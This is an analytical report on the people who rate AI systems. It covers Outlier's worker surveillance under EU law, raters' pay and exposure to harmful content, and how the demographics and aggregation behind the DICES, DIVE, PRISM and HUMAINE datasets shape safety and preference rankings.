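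A worker who can choose among several unmonitored projects loses little by refusing a monitored one, but a worker whose only available project that week is monitored must agree or go unpaid. Under the GDPR, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse it without detriment, and losing paid work is a clear detriment. In at least some cases, then, a worker's agreement would not legally count as consent. Scale AI's lawyers seem to have seen this problem, which would explain why the documents rely on something other than consent.

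If the company relies on legitimate interest, it has to show that it needs the data and that the workers' interests do not outweigh its own. Whether it can show this probably depends on the practice.

Some kind of identity check seems easy to justify. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement with a screenshot that appears to show an Outlier account. If a client pays for a French lawyer's rating of a model's legal advice but somebody else is using the account, the rating is worthless. Safety tests that compare raters from different countries or age groups would be especially vulnerable to this fraud.

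The method is harder to defend than the aim. The GDPR treats face measurements as a special category of data when a company uses them to identify someone, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify that use. The obvious alternative is explicit consent, which again has to be freely given, so workers would need another reasonable way to prove who they are. Scale AI's policy offers one only "under certain circumstances".

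Screen recording is easier to defend on a project that pays by the hour or involves an unreleased model than when it picks up a private message. Advertising trackers are the hardest to justify. According to its policy, Scale AI shares data with advertising networks to market itself on other sites, which does nothing to prevent fraud, protect clients or pay people correctly. EU law requires consent before a website places trackers on someone's device, unless they are strictly necessary for the service. If the captured traffic is accurate and workers had no real way to decline, the trackers look like the basis for noyb's strongest claim.

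Workers who dislike these terms may not find better ones elsewhere. Meridial, another platform, reserves the right in its *Privacy Policy* to record a worker's full screen during tasks and to use the camera to check the worker's identity and presence, including by eye tracking.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a law on platform work in 2024 and gave its member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The law covers online work as well as delivery and driving, and it applies whenever the work takes place in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It defines a platform as one that organises paid work at a client's request and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Judging by the available descriptions, Outlier meets this definition.

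One of the directive's two main parts deals with employment status. If the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law and court decisions still determine what counts as control, so an Outlier worker in Vienna may be classified differently from one in Rome. A worker who really is self-employed gains no right to a minimum wage.

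The other part limits automated management and protects self-employed workers too, which makes it more useful to raters in the short term. Several of its rules bear directly on the dispute with noyb:

- Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' private conversations. A screen picture that includes a personal message could break this rule.
- They may not identify a worker by comparing her face with a database of many people. Checking her selfie against her own identity document remains legal, but searching all accounts for the same face, a natural way to catch someone who runs several, appears to be banned.
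- A human being has to make any decision to suspend or close an account.
- Workers can demand an explanation if the platform refuses to pay them, and can ask for a review.

According to the directive's preamble, platform workers often have no genuine choice about consent because of the imbalance of power, so platforms should not rely on consent to process their personal data. This counters Scale AI's public defence almost directly, although the preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles.

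None of this settles the five complaints, which concern the GDPR and conduct before the deadline. It also does not help raters outside the EU, including many of the people in the pay disputes below.

### Pay and the case for the work

Outlier's advertised rates are well above the US minimum wage. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), former worker Steve McKinney alleged in a class action that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payment. Clarkson Law Firm, which sued Scale AI on workers' behalf, also accused it of requiring unpaid training time. Scale AI later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the claim that it had misclassified employees as contractors, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Because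 the case settled, it did not establish whether the workers were employees.

Unpaid waiting can lower data workers' effective hourly pay. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and fewer than a third were paid for that time. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective pay to less than $12 an hour. A union's survey probably attracts people with complaints, so these figures are better evidence that such conditions exist than of how common they are.

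Google hires its raters through a longer chain of companies. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on people who check answers from Google's Gemini models for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters" with specialist knowledge. Some workers said the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 or less, which is a concern for anyone who relies on their ratings.

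Days later, Bansal reported in WIRED that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 raters amid a dispute over conditions. Super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. Subcontracting like this makes it hard for raters to know which company is responsible for the labour protections that Kaushik and colleagues favour.

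Experts can earn far more. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers for AI work, said in an October 2025 funding announcement that its pay averaged more than $85 an hour. That self-reported average is a poor guide to what a generalist can expect, but the large pay gap suggests that a study's hourly rate means little without a description of who did the work.

There is also a good case for this work, because it needs no commute or fixed hours and people can fit it around studies, illness or childcare. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, though critical of the industry, describes a fairly typical candidate. John, from Brighton, was about to begin a PhD in literature and wanted some extra money when he saw an Outlier advertisement in December 2024. For someone like him, a few evening hours at the advertised rate could easily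 be better than a shift in a shop.

Scale AI has also made some changes in response to workers' feedback. Its *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* announced more detailed payment information, a wider choice of projects for more workers, and the option of naming a back-up project, which could help with waiting for tasks. Even the black market in accounts is evidence that people want the work, since those who buy European accounts presumably can't get the same tasks at home.

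But flexibility is most valuable to people who have other income. John could stop working if he disliked the monitoring or the content. Someone who pays the rent from Outlier is formally just as free to stop, but would lose the income they need for rent.

### Warnings about harmful content

To test whether a model produces violent or abusive text, somebody usually has to read some of it. The best-known case is from Kenya, where OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture, as Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023. OpenAI used the labeled text to build a filter for toxic text. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some workers described lasting distress, and Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

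Four former workers on the project petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 to investigate. The better-known court cases concern Sama's separate work moderating Facebook posts for Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based there, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether the moderators had suffered harm, but it makes it harder for a client to avoid a lawsuit by blaming its supplier.

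Higher pay has not removed the problem. One Google rater whom Bansal interviewed had taken a job with the vague title of writing analyst, expecting to write, but ended up reviewing violent and sexual material. She said that nobody had warned her or asked her to sign a consent form. Clarkson Law Firm similarly alleges that Scale AI made workers view gruesome content without guidelines or support, and that the content traumatised many of them. These allegations come from one side's lawyers, and the settlement over employment status did not test them.

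For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks in universities and companies. They found no standard procedure for telling workers about risks to their well-being. The established templates for documenting datasets and models cover how a team collected its data, but not how labelling it might affect workers. Whether a worker gets a warning therefore depends largely on whether the designer recognises the risk. The risk is easy to recognise in photographs of violence, but harder in a batch of ordinary conversations where one in 200 turns out to be about suicide, or in a task that asks workers to write abuse to provoke a model.

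Designers also have a reason to keep warnings mild, because a blunt one may drive people away when a project needs hundreds of raters by the end of the week. Workers are then the ones who face an unpleasant surprise. Most commercial rating never goes before an ethics board, which could insist on a franker warning.

In a follow-up study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian and colleagues held design sessions with 29 task designers, workers and platform representatives on how to improve warnings. The three groups need different things from a warning, and the researchers describe the resulting trade-offs. For instance, a detailed description lets a worker judge whether she can cope with a task, but it takes more effort to write and may itself be upsetting. A general label like "sensitive content" is quick to add but gives her very little information.

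Platforms are probably best placed to fix this. They could require designers to name the type of harmful material and estimate how often it appears, and let workers set in advance what they are willing to see. They could also pay workers who stop halfway, without lowering their rating for future work. This last measure matters most because a warning does little to protect workers who can't afford to act on it.

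Better warnings would also affect the ratings. Victims of abuse, and members of groups the abuse targets, may be more likely to skip a task after reading an honest description of it. Those who stay may find the material less disturbing and mark less of it as harmful. A team that gives proper warnings should therefore record how many people decline and, if they agree to share it, who they are. Otherwise it could judge a model safer than it is because the remaining raters are more tolerant.

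## Safety ratings by group: the DICES dataset

Careful raters can disagree about whether a chatbot reply is safe. Most safety tests collect three to five ratings per reply and keep only the most common answer, so the results don't show how much the choice of raters mattered. Google researchers built the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to measure this. It has far more raters per conversation than usual and links each rating to the rater's gender, age group, and race or ethnicity.

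### Conversations and raters

The conversations come from an earlier Google project in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, in at most five turns. The dataset has two parts, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, named after their sizes:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters excluded as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
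| Raters' location | India (93), US (80) | US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 (104 after exclusions) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Most later analyses use DICES-350 because every rater rated every conversation in it, which makes groups easier to compare. In DICES-990, each rater saw only some of the conversations.

The DICES-350 team wanted 120 raters, spread evenly over 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. After exclusions, the pool was fairly even by race, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Such a pool suits comparisons between groups but does not match the US population.

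The raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of Google's safety policy. If a rater answered "Yes" to any question, the team recorded that rater's overall verdict as unsafe. By this rule, just over 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

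The rule also magnifies small errors. If a rater wrongly answers "Yes" to 2% of questions, and her errors are independent, she will rate about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, because she answers 16 questions about each one.

Google's in-house safety experts rated the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the raters didn't know or didn't share.

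### Consent and pay

All raters signed a consent form, which the paper reprints. They knew beforehand that the conversations might be offensive, could stop at any time without penalty, and could skip any demographic question. Google reviewed the study internally.

The form lets Google keep, use or publish the answers for any purpose once it has removed identifying details. Other researchers have since used the ratings in ways that few raters would have guessed. *SimBench* (2025), for example, uses DICES-990 to test whether language models can imitate human answers. Raters also had to keep the agreement, and anything Google told them, confidential for five years. McKee worries about clauses of this kind, although nothing suggests that this one silenced anyone.

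The account of pay is confusing. Under the consent form, raters receive an incentive that "is not compensation". In the NeurIPS checklist, Aroyo and colleagues answered "Yes" to reporting the hourly wage and the total spent, but the section they pointed to contains neither. In a companion analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues describe the raters as paid contractors whose wage complied with living-wage laws where they worked. They withhold the amount, citing privacy, which is a weak reason because an average wage for a hundred people would not identify any of them. Perhaps Google reused a standard consent form for user studies while an outside vendor paid the wages.

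### How far the groups differed

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called this unsafe. The difference is easy to understand given the history of racist lynchings in the United States. But those percentages represent 9 of 25 people and 16 of 23, and the team chose the example from 350 conversations. Chance alone would produce gaps that large in a handful of them, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof.

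Average differences are less clear. Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES in a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse than others. Race had no clear effect by itself and the effect of gender was uncertain, but combinations of the two mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so.

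Some groups also reacted more strongly to severe content. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an unsafe verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The difference is large, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. Indigenous raters without a college education were also estimated to be about three times as likely as White raters to give an unsafe verdict, but the plausible range is 0.79 to 15.71 times, which includes no difference.

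The age results are best set aside because they are reported inconsistently. Homan and colleagues write in one place that older raters gave fewer safe ratings, and in another that younger raters were more likely to say unsafe. The age counts for DICES-350 also differ between papers. Aroyo and colleagues list 49 members of Generation Z and 27 people from Generation X or older among the 104 remaining raters. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) studies the same 104 people, but its breakdown adds up to 34 members of Generation Z and 42 people from Generation X or older.

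### How a pooled vote hides a group

Even a large and consistent difference between groups can vanish when a team combines the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate one answer:

- Group A has 80 raters, and 20% of them call the answer unsafe. That makes 16 votes.
- Group B has 20 raters, and 70% of them call it unsafe. That makes 14 votes.
- Together, 30 of the 100 raters say unsafe and 70 say safe.

The majority verdict is "safe", although most of group B disagrees. Recruiting equal numbers from each group would not change the verdict, because the pooled share of "unsafe" ratings would rise only to 45%. Group B would have to make up more than 60% of the pool to change it. If the usual five raters are drawn at random from this population, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them is from group B.

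A majority vote is less neutral than it sounds. It gives every rater the same weight, so whoever recruits the raters can influence the outcome. It can also leave a minority with answers that most of its members consider unsafe. And it treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would agree with for a dangerous medical tip.

A team can instead report the distribution of ratings, which here is 30% unsafe. This shows that raters disagreed, but the figure would be the same if both groups had objected at a rate of 30%. Readers need the separate rates of 20% and 70% to see the problem, so somebody has to decide which groups to list. The developer still has to choose how much objection is too much, and can easily do so without disclosing the choice.

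Group-level thresholds make that choice explicit. Under one such rule, an answer fails if more than half of any listed group calls it unsafe, so group B's 70% is enough to fail it. This in effect gives each listed group a veto, on the view that a product should be acceptable to all of them. But the chatbot may then refuse things most people want, and groups missing from the list get no veto.

Group vetoes are unreliable when groups are small. If ten groups each have nine raters, about the number of White men or Asian women in DICES-350, and the true rate of objection is 30% in every group, there is roughly a 65% chance that more than half the raters in at least one group will object just by luck. With 25 raters per group, the chance falls to about 16%. A team that wants group thresholds therefore needs few groups and many raters in each. A group threshold with enough raters seems the better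 default for severe harms, where a false alarm matters little by comparison, but a majority vote may be enough for matters of taste.

### Error or sincere disagreement

Much of this disagreement could be noise. Rating 350 unpleasant conversations is tedious, and some raters will misread a question or rush. Aroyo and colleagues accept that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from rater error, bad task design and unclear conversations.

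The 19 people excluded from DICES-350 included raters who finished suspiciously quickly and raters who gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also describe unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. Using this sign is risky in a study of disagreement because it can flag an attentive person with a rare opinion. Someone checked the flagged raters by hand before removing them, which reduces the risk but makes the decision depend on that person's judgement.

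Collecting many ratings per conversation helps because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If raters in both groups click at random equally often, the gap between the groups shrinks. Such clicking can hide a real difference, but it is a poor explanation for one that recurs across many conversations. A false difference could appear if one group were more careless than the other, for instance because its raters had worse training.

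As a further check, Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders, as they would if they shared a view. They then shuffled the demographic labels among the raters many times to see how often chance alone would give a ratio as extreme.

White men scored 1.26, Latina women 1.20, Black women 1.13 and Asian women 0.54. Age and gender by themselves made no significant difference. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, only the score for White men remained significant, and that group had nine people. They agreed largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

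A high score is decent evidence against random error, though a group could share a misunderstanding. A low score is harder to interpret, because the Asian women may have been careless or may have held varied opinions that the label "Asian" does not capture.

The most direct test would be to ask the same person the same question twice. If she contradicts herself, at least one answer was probably a slip, but the test could miss some slips because she might remember her first answer and repeat it. Google had some of what this test needs, because it collected ratings for the 990 conversations in two rounds and 13 people took part in both. Homan and colleagues' main analysis does not compare those people's answers across rounds. Repeating a few conversations for every rater would have taken little extra work and answered the sceptic better than any of the exclusions.

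### More conversations or more raters

A hundred ratings per conversation is expensive, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between rating many conversations a few times each and rating a few conversations many times. Google's answer, in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, March 2026), was that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), gives a more qualified answer.

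Pandita and colleagues simulated the choice, fitting their simulator to five sets of real ratings, including DICES-350. Two of the other four sets answer different questions about the same job-related tweets. For each imaginary item, the simulator draws a probability for each answer and generates human ratings from these probabilities. Model A answers with the same probabilities as the humans. Model B's probabilities are partly mixed with noise, so A is better by design. The team then checked how many ratings a test needs to detect that A is better at the usual level of statistical significance, and how best to divide those ratings.

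The result depends on the metric, meaning the way the test scores a model against the human ratings. These are the smallest sufficient budgets for the simulation based on DICES, with the number of conversations worked out from the other two figures:

| Metric | Total ratings | Ratings per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the model's most common answer matches the raters' | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
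| Total variation: the gap between the model's and the raters' spread of answers | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| Wins: on how many conversations one model comes closer to the raters' spread | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| KL divergence: another measure of the gap between the two spreads | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five simulations. For a team that only wants to know whether a model matches the majority, this contradicts the advice to use more than ten raters. For total variation, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 40 to 240. Korn and Welty explain that the metric should determine the strategy, but their main finding is easy to misread as a rule for every test.

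The last column of the table is the main reason for caution. Six conversations may be enough to show that one simulated model beats another, but they are too few for a safety team to cover hate speech, medical advice and self-harm. The simulator treats items as interchangeable draws from one distribution, so its results don't reflect the value of covering more kinds of harm.

The best number of ratings per conversation also changes if the team wants to estimate the difference between models precisely, and not only to show that it is statistically significant. In the DICES simulation, the estimate of total variation was most precise with seven ratings per conversation instead of 80. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because they could not afford to collect any.

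Related studies reach different conclusions about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also favours spending a budget on more ratings of fewer items, with up to 100 ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per item gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many items. A follow-up to the Google simulation, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounts for the same strict or lenient person rating many items. This raised the best number of raters for DICES from 40 to 100 on one metric and also increased the total budget.

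Smith, reporting for AIhub on a 2023 talk by Aroyo, writes that more of the DICES labels were ambiguous when there were fewer raters. The share was 23% to 35% with 20 to 50 raters, and about 40% or more with fewer than 20.

### Images: the DIVE dataset

DIVE, Google's successor to DICES, covers images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They recruited 23 to 25 people on Prolific for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. After attention checks, 637 raters remained. Each rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received ratings from 20 to 30 of the 30 groups.

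The paper describes the raters' terms much more clearly than the DICES paper does. The raters gave consent, an internal board approved the study, and each person received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. As a simple form of content warning, each image stayed hidden until the rater chose to see it, and raters could skip images.

Raters scored how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. Rastogi and colleagues express group differences as the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. For raters' own judgments of harm, this chance was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. The age difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

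The team also simulated how often pooling ratings would hide a group's objections. It repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for pairs that the group would usually flag and the others would pass. Among the 450 pairs that involved bias, it found between 24 and 28 such pairs, or about 6%, for each of three groups: Black, Latino and South Asian raters. The share is probably even smaller in ordinary use, because the team favoured pairs on which trained raters had already disagreed.

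In one test, a language model was a poor substitute for human raters, though it might be cheaper. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Google model to rate the images as a member of each group would. Its scores barely correlated with the human ones when it had no demographic information (0.02), and only weakly when it did (0.23). The model had just 4 billion parameters, so this is poor evidence about the best current models.

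### Raters' comments on the categories

Both datasets rest on the assumption that the researchers asked about the right kinds of harm. In *Just a Strange Pic*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI ethics, Wang, Díaz and colleagues tested this assumption by reading the 5,372 optional comments that DIVE's raters left. They argue that raters contest the safety categories they are given, which in this task were bias, sexual content and violence.

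Many comments do not fit those categories. Raters described fear, disgust or sadness, sometimes about images they had not marked as harmful. They saw a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, where a developer would see a technical fault. They also judged the prompt separately from the picture, though they had been instructed to focus on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Nudity often distracted raters from stereotypes in the same image, so a single label could miss the stereotypes.

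Ratings also depended on whether raters were asked about harm to themselves or harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters gave 1.09 and 1.23. Asking about others halves the gap between the two groups, from 0.39 to 0.19 points. If a task asks only whether an image is "harmful", each rater has to choose whose harm to consider, and some of their disagreement comes from that ambiguity.

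Wang and colleagues also checked whether women gave higher scores because so many of the images sexualised women. They removed the 350 pairs about sex or gender, and the difference between women's and men's scoring patterns hardly changed.

The comments are good evidence that the categories were too narrow, but weaker evidence that raters in general reject them. Raters commented on only about 17% of the pairs they saw, and a third of the raters never commented. Some comments simply express confusion. The paper's figures on moral reasoning are weaker still, because they come from a language model that made many mistakes on test data and was right only 31% of the time when it labelled a post as a concern about purity.

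The paper suggests letting raters give a primary and a secondary reason for calling something unsafe, which would be easy to adopt. A rater who objects to the nudity and the stereotype in an image could then record both objections.

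## Recruiting across countries: the PRISM dataset

DICES drew its raters from only two countries, and developers trained some of their early chatbots on feedback from very few people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for one influential model, and that 28 people in the United States supplied more than 80% of the feedback in an early Anthropic dataset. PRISM covers 1,500 people and links each person's background and stated values to their conversations with 21 language models and their ratings of the replies. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024.

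PRISM participants rated how good replies were rather than how safe they were, so the dataset matters to safety testing mainly for its evidence on recruitment and its unusually full documentation.

### Recruitment through Prolific

Kirk and colleagues recruited everyone through the platform Prolific in November and December 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. The next stage was six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to the participant, and two on something people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. 1,396 people reached this stage and held 8,011 conversations.

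The 75 countries that the paper advertises are participants' countries of birth, and 23 of them had only one participant each. Participants lived in 38 countries, and 48% lived in the US or the UK.

Those two countries had large samples because Prolific could match participants to the census only there. Elsewhere, the team opened separate studies, mostly one per country, and set quotas so that the busiest countries would not crowd out the rest. Workers had to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born, so that expatriates would not stand in for locals. (The survey later showed that 12% did not meet the second condition, but the team kept them.) The quotas made a large difference:

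| Country or region | Eligible workers on Prolific | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 341 |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 |
| Canada | 3,031 | 54 |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 69 |
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 |
| Israel | 272 | 61 |
| Rest of Asia | 32 | 18 |

A random draw of 1,500 people from the eligible pool would have included about six New Zealanders and probably nobody from Asia outside Israel. Quotas are still limited by the number of eligible people. The 18 people in the last row all lived in Japan or South Korea, and they made up more than half of the eligible workers in that region.

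For the US and UK samples, Prolific matched age, ethnicity and gender to simplified census figures. It matched each attribute separately, so combinations of them could still be out of proportion. Prolific also gives places that fill slowly, such as those for people over 65, to other groups. Kirk and colleagues compared the samples with recent census data and found that the UK sample was fairly close, but the US sample had too many white people and too many middle-aged people.

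They then selected smaller, better-balanced samples of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. These came within about seven percentage points of the census for each group, but some gaps were impossible to close. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 in one sample was 0.83 people, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. "Census-representative" is therefore a generous description, and it refers to only three attributes, which don't include education, income or politics.

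### Consent, pay and identifiers

PRISM is a useful example of documentation because the paper reprints the whole consent form. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the study. Participants learned who was running it, what both stages involved, and that the models might produce biased or harmful text. They also learned where they could complain and that the team would publish their answers under a number instead of a name.

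Some of the terms are less generous. Participants who stopped partway through a stage received no pay for it, whereas McKee recommends paying people for the time they have put in. Participants had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it. The dataset's terms of use let them ask the team to remove their entries after that, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

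The form describes future uses of the data as research. The published terms also allow people to use the dataset to develop AI systems, and the licence for participants' own words permits commercial use. Someone who agreed to help "future research" may not have expected a company to train a product on her views about religion.

Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The costs listed in the paper are approximate, but they come to £9.90 per person, or about £8.50 an hour for 70 minutes. The UK minimum wage for people aged 23 and over was £10.42 at the time. It does not normally apply to Prolific participants, who are not employees, but the paper's full disclosure shows that the pay still falls short of the minimum-wage rule in the NeurIPS code.

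To protect privacy, the team did not collect contact details or IP addresses, and the terms forbid users from trying to identify anyone. Software searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 167 passages written by participants, but the team read them all and found no personal information. This check would not catch other revealing details, such as a rare job in a small town. One participant lived in Iceland, where only 11 workers on Prolific were eligible, so an acquaintance might recognise that person from very few details. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of identification remains.

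PRISM records ethnicity and religion more carefully than most datasets do. Because no fixed list works in every country, participants described both in their own words, and they could decline to answer. They gave 264 different answers for ethnicity. A language model sorted these into groups, but some of its labels were guesses, such as "white" for "american", so two authors checked its work.

The team left offensive content in the dataset because safety researchers may need it. The paper reports that an automatic filter flagged 0.06% of the text, but the counts in its appendix work out to 0.6% overall and 1.7% for participants' messages to the models.

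### How the choice of participants changes the ranking

Kirk and colleagues compared the 21 models using the opening rounds of 6,669 conversations, taking equal numbers of each type from each participant. They ranked the models across all participants and then within one group at a time. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa.

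These are big moves in a list of 21, but PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. When the team drew random groups of 100 people from the whole dataset, the rankings were so noisy that the top ten models became hard to separate. With only 60 people, the order could easily change by chance, so the results for Asia and Africa are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

The choice of topic also affected the ranking. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in those open to any subject, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Topics also varied by group. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A model may therefore rank low in a group because of the topics its members raise, even if they have the same tastes as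 everyone else.

Kirk and colleagues simulated how recruitment affects a committee's choice of one model for everybody. They drew some committees of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample, and others of 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each committee chose the model its members rated highest on average, and the team checked how well that model suited the rest of the sample.

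Smaller committees were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample liked less, and all-male committees also did worse than mixed ones. All-white committees did better for the whole sample than representative committees of the same size, but worse for non-white participants. Presumably they picked the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would see the all-white committee as an improvement.

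No committee could have picked a model that pleased most people. The best model on this measure in the US sample came top in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with about 25% for a model picked at random from the four in each round. Even a perfect sample would therefore leave the problem, also found in DICES, of how to combine the ratings of people who disagree.

### The sampling frame and the limits of weighting

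A sampling frame is the pool from which researchers draw their sample. PRISM's sampling frame was Prolific's list of workers, so nobody outside that list could take part, however carefully the quotas were set.

The frame left out people without internet access. The task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone. The language requirement also affected who was recruited within the countries that PRISM covers. Mexicans who speak fluent English and do paid tasks online are probably better educated than most Mexicans, so the 69 recruits there reveal little about Mexico as a whole.

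Many countries had no participants, including India, China, Nigeria and Brazil. All of the eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. The pool has since grown to more than 200,000 people in 45 countries, according to Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), but that is still less than a quarter of the world's countries.

Stratification and weighting are the two standard ways to correct an unbalanced sample. To stratify, researchers divide the population into groups before collecting data and recruit a set number of people from each. To weight, they adjust the data afterwards so that answers count for more if they come from underrepresented groups and less if they come from overrepresented ones. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

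Suppose that people over 50 are half the population but only 200 of the 1,000 people in a sample:

- Each person over 50 gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5.
- Each of the 800 others gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625.

If 60% of the older group and 30% of the younger group prefer a model, the raw result is 36% and the weighted result is 45%, the correct figure for a population split evenly between the two groups.

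The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 people. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(200 × 2.5 + 800 × 0.625)² ÷ (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,562.5 = 640

The survey is now about as precise as a balanced survey of 640 people. For a result near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

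Loss of precision is the smaller problem, since a team can recruit more people. Weighting also assumes that the 200 older people in the sample resemble those who are missing. If all 200 do paid tasks on a computer, a weight of 2.5 uses their answers to represent people who have never used one. Weighting cannot help when a group has no members in the sample, so it could not have supplied answers from the Asian women missing from PRISM, or from anyone living in India.

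### HUMAINE: more people in two countries

Prolific's own study, HUMAINE, recruited far more people than PRISM, but only in the US and UK. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants who compared 28 models. Each participant chose a subject, talked to two unnamed models at once, and judged which was better overall and on four narrower measures. The team recruited by quota for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

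The paper's 119,890 judgments amount to just over one conversation per participant, although people could take part several times, so the participant figure may count completed tasks rather than distinct people.

Petrova and colleagues also weighted the results. They describe all the weights as census data, including those for political affiliation, which neither country's census records.

Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it dropped from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, which exaggerates differences in rank, but this applies to all three attributes, so it does not explain why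 age stands out.

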